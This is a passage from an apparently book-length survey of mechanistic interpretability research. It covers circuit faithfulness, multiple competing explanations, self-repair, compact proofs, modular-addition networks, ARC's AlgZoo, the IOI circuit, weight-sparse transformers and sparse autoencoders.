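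Faithfulness scores can rank circuits in the wrong order. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of circuits of equal size and counted how often the one with the better faithfulness score was worse at reproducing the model's answers on new prompts. On a task where the model has to complete a year with a later one, this happened in 4.4% of pairs with resampling-based scores and 53.4% with zero ablation. Part of that gap arises because they also used resampling to judge which circuit was better. But among circuits found by four automatic search methods, the rate was 13–24% even with resampling, so a better search algorithm won't help if choosing by score then selects the wrong circuit.

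### Several explanations for one network

These tests might still be worth running if only one explanation could pass them. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked this on networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. Simple logic gates can do this in different ways, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or checking separately for "A without B" and "B without A".

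Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits and then tried to interpret them. They deleted parts of the network in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they listed every consistent way to read its neurons as logic gates, and found 535.8 readings on average, or 45,543 in total. There are so many because a neuron's activation is a number, and someone has to choose which values count as 0 and which as 1. In one network, the same neuron could be read as an "A implies B" gate with the boundary at 0.151 or as a "not A" gate with the boundary at 0.397.

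They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and using interchange interventions to look for them in the network. They found both algorithms with perfect accuracy, in 159 different placements.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit method and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm method. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Choosing the smallest circuit did not yield a unique explanation either. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

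XOR is an unusually permissive task, so this result does not show that reverse engineering is hopeless. XOR has only four inputs, which leaves just 16 pairs to swap between, and many explanations will pass so few tests. Méloux and colleagues found that the number of explanations fell when they trained one network to compute several gates at once, at least up to four gates. A language model has to do far more with each of its parts, which might reduce the number further. But they point out that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models has to show that it does.

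Later studies reach different conclusions about how much the multiplicity matters. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a single copying task from five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, varying only how common the copied tokens were. The circuits looked different, but the connections found for rare tokens also worked for common ones and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. The search seems to have picked different parts of one redundant mechanism. The result is more convincing because the same tests detected a difference in small networks that used two separate rules. However, the tests could not have detected differences inside a single attention head.

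*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), by contrast, reports that its alternative circuits were not functionally interchangeable. Researchers therefore have to test each circuit under the other's conditions to find out whether two circuits that look different are versions of one mechanism.

More varied interventions can also reduce the number of candidate explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example in which two nodes, A and B, each copy the input X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces the output perfectly, and so does one with only B. If X is 1 and A is forced to 0, the circuit with only A predicts an output of 0, but the real output is 1 because B is still 1. Forcing B to 0 rules out the other circuit in the same way, which leaves the correct explanation that both nodes matter.

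### Self-repair

The same example shows why ablation can mislead. Removing either A or B alone changes nothing, but removing both breaks the network. A researcher who removed one node at a time would conclude that neither matters.

Language models also have backup components, which sometimes do little until the main component fails. Wang and colleagues found attention heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name to the output. When they removed all of these heads, the model's preference for the right name fell by only about 5% because other heads took over, an effect called self-repair. An ablation therefore measures a component's normal contribution minus whatever other components make up for, and may greatly understate that contribution.

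Negative heads, which lower the score of the answer the model is about to give, cause a similar distortion. Suppose one head adds 10 points to the score of "Mary" and, as a result, a later negative head subtracts 4. If a researcher removes the first head, the negative head no longer subtracts its 4 points, so the score drops by 6 instead of 10. If the researcher leaves the negative head out of the circuit, the circuit will give "Mary" a higher score than the full model does, which is one way a faithfulness score can exceed 100%.

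Ablation can also make a component look necessary when it isn't. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) constructs a network whose three hidden nodes contribute x, −x and x for inputs between 0 and 1, so that the output is x. Removing any one node gives a wrong answer, either 0 or 2x. But the first two nodes cancel, so removing both leaves the output unchanged, which can't be found by removing one node at a time and stopping whenever the output changes.

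Testing components in groups would catch such cases, but there are too many groups to test. The 2,560 attention heads in Olmo 3 32B form about 3.3 million pairs, and a backup can involve more than two heads.

### Proofs instead of samples

All of these experiments test only a sample of the possible inputs and interventions. A proof can cover every input, and an explanation can make the proof shorter. For the carrying machine, the explanation reduced the number of cases to check from 10,000 to 300.

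Gross, Agrawal and colleagues applied this idea to trained networks in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Their small transformers had to pick the largest number in a short list, and each proof guaranteed a minimum accuracy across all possible lists. The simplest proof runs the model on every list. This gives the exact accuracy, but with 64 possible numbers, there are already 16.8 million lists of four. A proof that uses the model's mechanism can be much shorter. If an attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to, one can check how the head treats each number and bound how much the other numbers in a list could distort the output, without going through every list.

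Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs generally guaranteed less, but a more faithful account of the mechanism gave a tighter bound. This makes the quality of an explanation measurable, because a better explanation should allow a shorter proof, a stronger guarantee or both. Unlike the swapping tests, this measure also penalises vagueness, because saying that the whole network matters does not shorten the proof.

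The main difficulty was the part of the network that the explanation did not cover. Suppose a model's output includes 100 small unexplained terms, each between −0.1 and 0.1. If they are unrelated, they will mostly cancel, and their sum will usually be less than 1. A proof can't assume they are unrelated, so it has to allow for a sum of 10, which may be enough to change the answer. These allowances add up from one step to the next. In a model with dozens of layers, they would probably leave no useful guarantee unless the explanation covered much more of the network.

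### Whether complete understanding is possible

Leo Gao, who led the OpenAI work on weight-sparse transformers, wrote in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a post from late 2025, that the strictest measures anyone can devise give "a score of precisely zero for all extant interp techniques". Researchers therefore have to use weaker ones. Even the test that uses the average over all training text, which Gao's own circuits passed, is weaker than full causal scrubbing. A strict enough measure gives no credit for a partial explanation, so methods that score zero may still have found something, but nobody has a complete explanation by that standard.

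Gao sees this as a reason to work towards stricter measures. A commenter under the post objected that complete understanding is unattainable if it means that a person can answer any question about the model without handing the question to another system. That person would have to hold everything the model has absorbed, and models absorb more of the world's detail than any human mind can hold.

This seems right, but it may demand more than understanding requires. A person might understand how a model retrieves birthdays without memorising them, just as a librarian can understand how a catalogue works without knowing every entry. The commenter anticipated a similar reply, in which the person looks up the relevant detail for each question and can take as long as necessary, and objected that a perfect answer would still require an argument that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates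 it. The adding machine whose extra wire spoiled a single sum is a small example of this problem.

A computer could do some of this work by checking a proof that no person could read. A person would then need only to understand the statement being proved and have reason to trust the checker. Some statements are also much easier to prove than others. But the proofs by Gross and colleagues concern tiny models, and their trouble with leftover terms is a numerical example of the commenter's point. The objection holds for now when the question is open-ended and the model is a large language model.

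The remaining option is to give up on certainty and use heuristic arguments, which give a best estimate by treating parts of a model as unrelated until someone finds a connection between them. The heuristic estimate for the sum of the 100 leftover terms would be around 1 or less, while a proof has to allow for 10. The commenter used to be more optimistic about this approach but now thinks self-repair and negative heads make it hard in practice.

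Both are connections between parts that look separate. If a main head and its backup each fail 10% of the time, treating them as unrelated gives an estimate that both fail 1% of the time. If the backup comes on only when the main head fails, and nobody has noticed, the estimate of the backup's normal contribution will also be wrong. Researchers can correct such an estimate once they find the connection, and they can check whether it predicts a measurable quantity such as the model's loss. So the approach may work well for average behaviour, but it is much weaker for rare cases. Researchers could use a heuristic argument to estimate the faulty adding machine's accuracy at 100%, which is off by only 0.01 percentage points, without finding the wire.

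The commenter supported most of the research called ambitious, but also wondered why anyone who had scaled the goal back this far would still call it ambitious.

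## Small networks taken apart completely

Even if nobody can fully understand a large model, researchers can test how completely they can understand a small network. Starting with a system that people designed helps, because researchers can check the results of a method against the design.

### A chip with a known design

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. It has 3,510 transistors, and engineers understand it at every level, from the instructions it carries out to the layout of the silicon. A simulator gave Jonas and Kording the state of every transistor at every moment, far better data than anyone has about a brain. They started up three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and studied the chip as if they did not know its design.

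"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" removed a chip's transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 mattered for only one or two games, but none of them is specialized for a game such as Donkey Kong. They do simple jobs, such as adding binary digits, that those games happened to need while starting up.

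Other methods were misleading in similar ways. Some transistors switched on at a rate that closely followed the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although none of them helped set it directly. A statistical test for influence between regions correctly showed that the registers, which store numbers, affect the accumulator, which collects results, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. When Jonas and Kording compressed the activity of all the transistors into six signals, they recovered the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Both are real, but neither reveals that the chip works by fetching an instruction, decoding it, switching on the circuit it requires and storing the result.

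So complete data and clean experiments on single parts do not automatically reveal the algorithm a system runs. The study is weaker evidence against the methods themselves, because starting a game involves many different operations. Jonas and Kording thought removing transistors would have taught them more if the chip had been repeating a single operation. A small network trained on one task meets that condition.

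### Addition on a circle

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as hours do on a clock. Modulo 113, the sum of 100 and 50 is 37, because 150 − 113 = 37. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. At first the network memorised these sums and failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it became almost perfect on the others too, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

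Nanda and colleagues found that the network places the numbers on circles. For a frequency k, it represents the number a by the cosine and sine of the angle wₖa, where

wₖ = 2πk / 113

Adding two numbers then amounts to adding two angles, and complete turns drop out automatically. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, adding one to a number increases its angle by 14/113 of a circle, or about 44.6°. Ignoring complete turns, the angle for 100 is 140.2° and the angle for 50 is 70.1°. These add up to 210.3°, which is the angle for 37.

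The network has only the cosines and sines of these angles to work with, but two school identities are enough to combine them:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

The last matrices compare the result with every possible answer c, using a similar identity, and add up the comparisons for the five frequencies:

score(c) = Σₖ αₖ · cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

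where the αₖ are positive numbers. For 100 + 50 and c = 37, the bracket is 113, which is a whole number of turns at every frequency, so all five cosines are 1. A single frequency would work badly. At frequency 14, the number 45 lies only 3.2° from 37 and gets a cosine of 0.998. But at frequency 35 it lies almost opposite 37. If all five frequencies have equal weight, 37 scores 5, while 45 scores about 1.4 and 38 scores about −2.

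Nanda and colleagues checked this account by fitting the formula to the network's scores, and it explained 95% of the variance. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula at a single frequency. Replacing those neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3% and left the accuracy unchanged. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores made the network perform much worse, whereas removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%.

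Knowing the mechanism also let Nanda and colleagues watch the algorithm develop during training, by measuring how well the network did with only the five frequencies. The algorithm formed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while accuracy on new sums was still low. Accuracy jumped afterwards, as a penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers. They could not predict when the jump would happen, though, and analysing one small network took a lot of manual work.

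A mechanism can also stay hidden because researchers describe it in the wrong terms. Earlier studies of modular multiplication had found networks using all frequencies at once, which looked like a much messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this apparent messiness to how the networks were analyzed. Modulo 113, every number except 0 is a power of 3. For example, 9 is 3² and 27 is 3³, so multiplying them only requires adding the exponents 2 and 3. Arranging the numbers by exponent revealed that the network uses few frequencies and multiplies by adding the exponents on a circle.

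### The Clock and the Pizza

Similar networks may not all use the same algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied addition modulo 59 and called the algorithm above the Clock. The Clock must multiply a value from one input by a value from the other, which attention can do. They also trained a network with fixed, uniform attention, which can only add the two input vectors before the neurons process them. In effect, the neurons receive the midpoint between two points on the circle.

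The midpoint is almost enough. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies towards 2, and so does the midpoint between 12 and 4. The midpoint between 7 and 9 lies on the opposite side, towards 8. All three pairs add up to 4 on the clock, and all three midpoints lie on one line through the centre. The network therefore has to work out which line the midpoint is on, or in which pair of opposite pizza slices. The scores of the two algorithms are

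Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, which is zero when the two numbers are opposite each other. For example, the pairs 1 and 7, and 2 and 8, have different sums but the same midpoint, at the centre. Networks make up for this by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another.

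Both algorithms can give perfect answers, but in the Pizza the score of the right answer should depend on the difference between the two inputs. Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in the network with uniform attention. When they restricted the network to one circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%. The network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three. They also varied the strength of attention and the width of the layers, and found a fairly sharp boundary between networks that looked like Clocks and networks that looked like Pizzas.

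Most of Zhong and colleagues' networks fit neither description. Only 34% of one-layer networks with perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in clean circles, and only 6–12% of networks with two to four layers did. They left a detailed analysis of the others for later.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one strategy, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. A frequency narrows down the answer as a remainder does, but less exactly. Each neuron responds to a group of answers that lie close together on its frequency's circle, as 37 and 45 do at frequency 14, and the network outputs the answer that fits all the groups.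 McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies needed to separate the correct answer clearly from the rest grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the networks they trained followed this pattern.

Much the same group later examined hundreds of trained networks in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) and found that neurons received essentially the midpoint in both kinds. This was true even of a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of the Clock. In that network, two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation in a group of neurons. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

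If they are right, this also affects the original result, because the Clock was the explanation of that network. Everyone agrees about the circles, the frequencies and the final cosine formula, but not about how the network gets from two positions on a circle to their sum. So the best-known example of a fully reverse-engineered network still has a contested step, even though the explanation had passed several ablation tests. The two kinds of network did differ on some of Zhong and colleagues' measures, and part of the disagreement is about how much networks must differ to count as using different algorithms.

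### Models with fewer than 1,500 parameters

In January 2026, the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. The largest one that ARC more or less fully understands has 32.

ARC has an unusual definition of an explanation of a model, which is a mechanistic estimate of the model's loss. To make one, you calculate how well the model performs by reasoning about the consequences of its weights. Running the model on random examples also gives an estimate, but doesn't explain anything. (In practice, ARC estimates accuracy, which is closely related to loss.) A mechanistic estimate can be very crude, such as estimating, before looking at any weights, that a model that chooses between ten positions will be right 10% of the time. A good explanation should give a much better estimate. The calculation doesn't have to be intuitive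 to people, and ARC calls its approach ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not "interpretability".

The networks that ARC has studied longest have to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They read one number x at a time and update the values h of a few neurons:

h ← ReLU(W·h + u·x)

where W and u contain weights and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. After the last number, another matrix turns h into a score for each position. With d neurons and n numbers, the network has d² + d + nd weights.

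For two neurons and two numbers, that makes 10 weights, and the task is just to point to the smaller number. ARC's analysis led to a handmade version that always gets this right. Its neurons p and q start at zero, and both change at once:

p ← ReLU(q − p + x)

q ← ReLU(p − q − x)

The score for the first position is p − q, and the score for the second is q − p. For the list 5, 3, the neurons hold 5 and 0 after the first number, and 0 and 2 after the second. The scores are −2 and 2, so the network correctly picks the second position. In effect, it subtracts one number from the other.

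The trained network's weights are less tidy. ARC divided the possible inputs into six regions, and in four of them the weights guarantee the right answer. In the other two, the network compares multiples of the two numbers, and the multipliers agree to about one part in 2,048, so it can go wrong only when the numbers are almost equal. This gives an estimated error rate of 1/(2π × 2,048), or roughly 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The estimate took a few operations, whereas sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

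ARC uses surprise accounting to decide whether this counts as full understanding. The method adds up, in bits, the coincidences that an explanation relies on and any that it leaves unexplained. A fact that was equally likely to be true or false adds one bit, and an agreement to one part in 2¹¹ adds 11.

| What ARC checked in the 10-weight network | Surprise |
|---|---|
| Signs of the 10 weights, and whether 4 of them are larger or smaller than 1 | 14 bits |
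| Which multiplier is larger in each of 4 regions | 4 bits |
| Close agreement of the multipliers in 2 regions | 22 bits |
| Accuracy still unexplained after these checks | about 0 bits |
| Total | about 40 bits |

Training selects weights that work from a huge number that don't, which explains some coincidences. By this standard, fully understanding a model requires the total surprise to be no larger than the number of bits of optimization used to select it. ARC thinks a total of 40 bits plausibly meets this standard. The standard also excludes explanations that merely list every case. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so for a much deeper network such a list would contain far more surprise than the weights could account for.

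The network with 32 weights has four neurons, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries among the weights to avoid checking every region separately, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. ARC is less sure that its understanding of this network is complete.

ARC made a serious attempt to understand a larger network, but failed. The network has 16 neurons and 432 weights, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC did find some meaningful parts. Two neurons together track the largest number so far, and three others each compare the latest number with a running maximum, which in two cases leaves out a recent number. Maxima that leave out one number are useful for this task. In the list 4, 9, 7, leaving out the 4 or the 7 gives a maximum of 9, but leaving out the 9 gives 7, the second-largest number. ARC built a network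 by hand that uses 22 neurons to compute all ten of these maxima, and it was right 99% of the time.

But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network have dense connections, and ARC could not match them to neurons in the handmade one. ARC's approximations also got worse for more complicated neurons. So ARC has a plausible account of several neurons and a good method for the task, but it cannot work out from the weights why the network gets about one list in 21 wrong. In many studies of larger models, this much understanding would count as a success.

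ARC now concentrates on an easier target than full understanding, which is to match the accuracy of sampling with the same amount of computation. This is still demanding. Running the network on 10,000 random lists would measure its accuracy with a typical error of

√(0.953 × 0.047 / 10,000) ≈ 0.002

or 0.2 percentage points. A mechanistic estimate that used as much computation would have to come at least as close, on average over many variants of the network, because a single estimate could be right by luck. ARC would consider this a major breakthrough for the 432-weight network. One reason to want such a method is that sampling easily misses rare events, such as the single wrong answer of the adding machine with the extra wire.

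When ARC posed this as an open challenge, several readers posted analyses. One closely fitted the values of four neurons using the largest number so far, the second largest, and how long ago the largest had appeared. Another found that almost any ablation badly hurt the network's performance, and that the network seems to encode its answer in two different ways, depending on whether the largest number comes before or after the second largest. A follow-up worked out which neurons are active at each step, which reduces the later steps to matrix multiplication for any given order of the two numbers. These analyses still relied on patterns observed by running the network, and the readers had not derived its accuracy from the weights when they posted them.

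*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reaches the target for a different case, wide feed-forward networks with random weights. The method has good guarantees only before training, because training makes the weights less random. The paper suggests treating a trained network as a structured part plus a random part. If that worked, developers could train a model to avoid a dangerous event that had never appeared in its samples.

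### Circuits in two kinds of language model

A language model does far more than one task, so researchers usually try to explain one behaviour at a time. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found the circuit with which GPT-2 small picks "Mary" to complete the sentence about John buying flowers. They worked backwards from the output. At each stage they replaced the signal from one attention head to a later part with the signal from a prompt with different names, and noted which replacements weakened the preference for "Mary". The resulting circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven groups, and its main steps are:

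1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has appeared before and record where.
2. At the end of the prompt, other heads pick up this information and steer attention away from "John".
3. A last group of heads attends to the remaining name and copies it to the output.

This suggests that repeating "Mary" as well could cause errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model assigned the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from less than 1%. Inserting a sentence about John instead had no such effect. They admitted that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

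The circuit failed the hardest test that Wang and colleagues gave it. If the circuit is complete, removing the same heads from it and from the full model should reduce their performance equally. This held for random sets of heads. But when the researchers searched for the sets that made the gap between circuit and model largest, it reached 3.09 points. The intact model's whole preference for the right name was only 3.56 points. They also left the feed-forward layers unexplained, although the model cannot do the task without them.

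Gao and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code in a way that favours simple circuits, instead of looking for such circuits in an ordinary model. After every update, the training program set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remained nonzero.

Researchers worked out how one of these models closes a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text. Besides the two neurons, the mechanism uses two channels of the attention head, each carrying one number.

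| | Names in GPT-2 small | Quotation marks in a weight-sparse model |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Ordinary | Sets nearly all weights to zero |
| Main parts | 26 attention heads | 2 neurons, 2 attention channels |
| Weights involved | About 200,000 in each head | 9 |
| Still unexplained | Feed-forward layers and some attention patterns | What the same parts do on other text |

A second circuit uses six channels to detect whether a list in the code is inside another list. It marks each opening bracket, averages the marks over the text so far and checks whether the average is high enough. This leads to a less obvious prediction than the trick with "Mary" did. The model should mistake a long nested list for a simple one, because the average falls as the text gets longer. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1, but two in 40 tokens give only 0.05. The model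 did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

These circuits are small because Gao and colleagues trained the models to have small circuits. Ordinary models with the same loss needed circuits about 16 times larger, on average over 20 tasks. A weight-sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They chose which circuits to interpret by hand because those circuits looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. Even for the quotation circuit, the explanation covers only nine of the 41 connections between the circuit's four parts and the rest of the model.

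The benefit seems to extend beyond a few chosen circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

### Whether the results carry over to large models

The main reason for optimism is that different networks may learn similar mechanisms, so that small ones show researchers what to look for in large ones. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' work on modular addition supports this for one task. Wang and colleagues also found induction heads in their circuit. These heads, already known from earlier work, attend to whatever followed a previous occurrence of the current token. This usually helps a model continue a repeated sequence, but in GPT-2 small it helped the model identify a repeated name. A catalogue of components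 from small models would therefore help researchers recognize the same components elsewhere, but could mislead them about what those components do.

There is some direct evidence that weight-sparse models resemble ordinary ones. Largely the same tokens are hard for both to predict, and both make the mistake with long nested lists. Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with extra layers that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to output the other type. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

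Neat results become rarer as networks grow even slightly. Clean circles were less common in modular-addition networks with more than one layer, and ARC got stuck between 32 and 432 weights. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next larger version, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads that directly affected the answer, but some of these attended to neither name. Gao and colleagues expect that even if their method scaled well, explanations of complex behaviour would be enormous, and people might need automated help to understand them. They also accept that capable models may do some things in ways that can't be described simply.

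ARC argues that understanding the networks in AlgZoo is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model, which can easily do the same tasks. But a larger model might compute the second-largest number in a way that is easier to follow. The network that ARC could not fully explain does the task with 16 neurons, while the handmade version uses 22. Gao and colleagues found that, with the same number of nonzero weights, wider sparse models were both more capable and easier to interpret. Some of the difficulty of AlgZoo may therefore come from the networks having so few neurons. A language model has far more neurons but also uses them for far more tasks, so it may be just as short of them.

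## Breaking large models into features, circuits and neurons

A network that is short of neurons might use each one for several purposes, and early studies seemed to find this. The best-known case is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model from 2014, that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. Such neurons make the weights hard to interpret, because a strong connection from the cat-and-car neuron to a later one could relate to cats, cars or both.

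### More features than neurons

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, a hypothesis that Elhage and colleagues developed in 2022. A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's processing, that the activations represent. The hypothesis is that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space, instead of its own neuron, and letting the features overlap.

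Two neurons are enough to show how this can work. Suppose they have to represent three features, A, B and C, and each feature that is present adds these numbers to their activations:

A: (1, 0)  B: (−0.5, 0.87)  C: (−0.5, −0.87)

The three directions are 120° apart. Neuron 1 changes with all three features and neuron 2 with two of them, so both would look polysemantic. A later neuron can still detect A by multiplying the activations by A's direction and adding up the products. The result is 1 if only A is present and −0.5 if only B or only C is, and a ReLU turns the −0.5 into zero. This works as long as the features appear one at a time. If A and B are both present, their readings drop to 0.5. If all three are present, the activations cancel to zero, just as if no features were present.

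Superposition therefore causes little interference when features are rare, and most of the things a text can be about are rare. Larger networks also have room for many more directions that overlap only slightly. In Olmo 3 32B, where each vector has 5,120 numbers, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√5,120, or 1.4%, compared with 50% in the example.

If networks do work this way, single neurons are the wrong place to look, and a researcher first has to find the directions.

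### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to find them. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each set of activations x as a combination of a few dictionary entries. An encoder calculates how strongly each entry is present, and a decoder adds up the entries in those proportions:

z = ReLU(E · (x − b) + c)

x̂ = D · z + b

Each column of D is one direction, and zᵢ is the strength of entry i. In the original version, training minimises

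‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σᵢ zᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, which measures how far the rewritten activations are from the real ones. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. In the example above, a dictionary with entries for A, B and C can rewrite B with one entry at strength 1. A dictionary with entries along the two neurons' axes would need two entries for B, with strengths of 0.5 and 0.87. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the penalty is 1 for the first dictionary and 1.37 for the second, so training pushes the dictionary toward the directions that the network uses.

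That preference depends on the features being rare. The formula has no term for meaning, so researchers have to infer what an entry stands for from the texts that activate it, often with the help of another language model. They usually call the entries features, though whether the model itself uses a given entry is a separate question.

Dictionaries from large models contain many entries that make sense. In 2024 Anthropic trained dictionaries with up to 34 million entries on Claude 3 Sonnet for *Scaling Monosemanticity*. One entry responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in English, in other languages and in photographs. When the researchers forced this entry to a high value, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations and claimed to be the bridge. Harding's third criterion for a representation calls for this kind of induced mistake, so the experiment is better evidence that the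 entry represents the bridge than a list of texts that activate the entry.

Some entries are quite abstract. The Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes much of its interpretability work, describes entries for body parts in a base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers gave the model a picture of a dog as SVG code, which specifies shapes and coordinates. Many of the body-part entries that responded to this code also responded to a face made of typed characters. An entry for eyes responded to two @ signs in the face if an underscore and a few slashes suggested a forehead around them. It stopped responding when the researchers moved the eyes above that outline. Other entries affect the output, including one that makes the model more likely to mention a smile.

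### What a dictionary loses

The 34-million-entry dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. The missing part included some ordinary knowledge. Claude could list all the boroughs of London, but Anthropic found entries for only about 60% of them.

To find out whether the missing part matters, researchers replace the model's activations with the reconstruction x̂, run the remaining layers and see how much worse the model predicts the next token. A common score compares this with setting the activations to zero:

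share of loss recovered = (L₀ − L_D) / (L₀ − L)

Here L is the intact model's loss, L_D is the loss when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the activations, and L₀ is the loss when zeros replace them. If these are 2.00, 2.25 and 12.00, the dictionary recovers 97.5% of the loss. But zeroing the activations damages the model so much that even a mediocre reconstruction gets a high score. A much older and weaker language model would also score well on this measure.

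In 2024 the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq converted the loss into effective training compute instead. The idea is to ask how much computation it would take to train an ordinary model that predicts text equally badly. By an early rule of thumb, a model's loss is proportional to

C^(−0.05)

where C is the computation spent on training. Using a tenth of the computation therefore raises the loss by a factor of about 1.12, from 2.00 to roughly 2.25. So a dictionary that recovers 97.5% of the loss in this example also throws away the benefit of 90% of the training.

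The result for a real model was about the same. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a dictionary of 16 million entries that OpenAI trained on GPT-4's activations, using 40 billion tokens. When the dictionary's reconstruction replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. Two models with the same loss can be good at different things, so this does not mean that the dictionary captures a tenth of what GPT-4 knows. But what a model learns late in training probably includes much of what sets it apart from weaker models, which is what people most want to understand.

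### Better dictionaries

Part of the loss came from the sparsity penalty, which makes the autoencoder underestimate the strength of every entry. If an entry's true strength is 1, the autoencoder minimises (1 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the estimate is 0.9. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues separated deciding whether an entry is present from estimating its strength, and applied the penalty only to the decision. This gave them more accurate reconstructions with the same number of active entries.

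OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4 had no such penalty, because it kept a fixed number of the strongest entries for each token and set the rest to zero. Changes to training also left few dead entries, meaning ones that never become active and so waste space. Anthropic's revised method in the Transformer Circuits Thread gives each entry a threshold and leaves any value above it unchanged.

Dictionaries are also much easier to get than they used to be. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing them, has dictionaries for open models such as Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5, gpt-oss and Olmo 3 32B.

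Larger dictionaries help, but slowly. For GPT-4, OpenAI's researchers found that the reconstruction error, as a share of the error from always guessing the average activations, roughly followed

0.09 + 0.056 · C^(−0.084)

where C is the computation spent on the autoencoder as a fraction of GPT-4's own training. If this held far beyond the range they tested, an autoencoder that cost as much to train as GPT-4 would still have an error of about 15%, and no amount of computation would get it below 9%. Simpler methods have also matched or beaten dictionaries on some practical tasks.

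Even a more accurate sparse autoencoder would describe the activations at only one place in the model. It can show that a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature is active in layer 30, but not which earlier features activated it or how later layers use it, and explaining an answer requires knowing both.

### Attribution graphs

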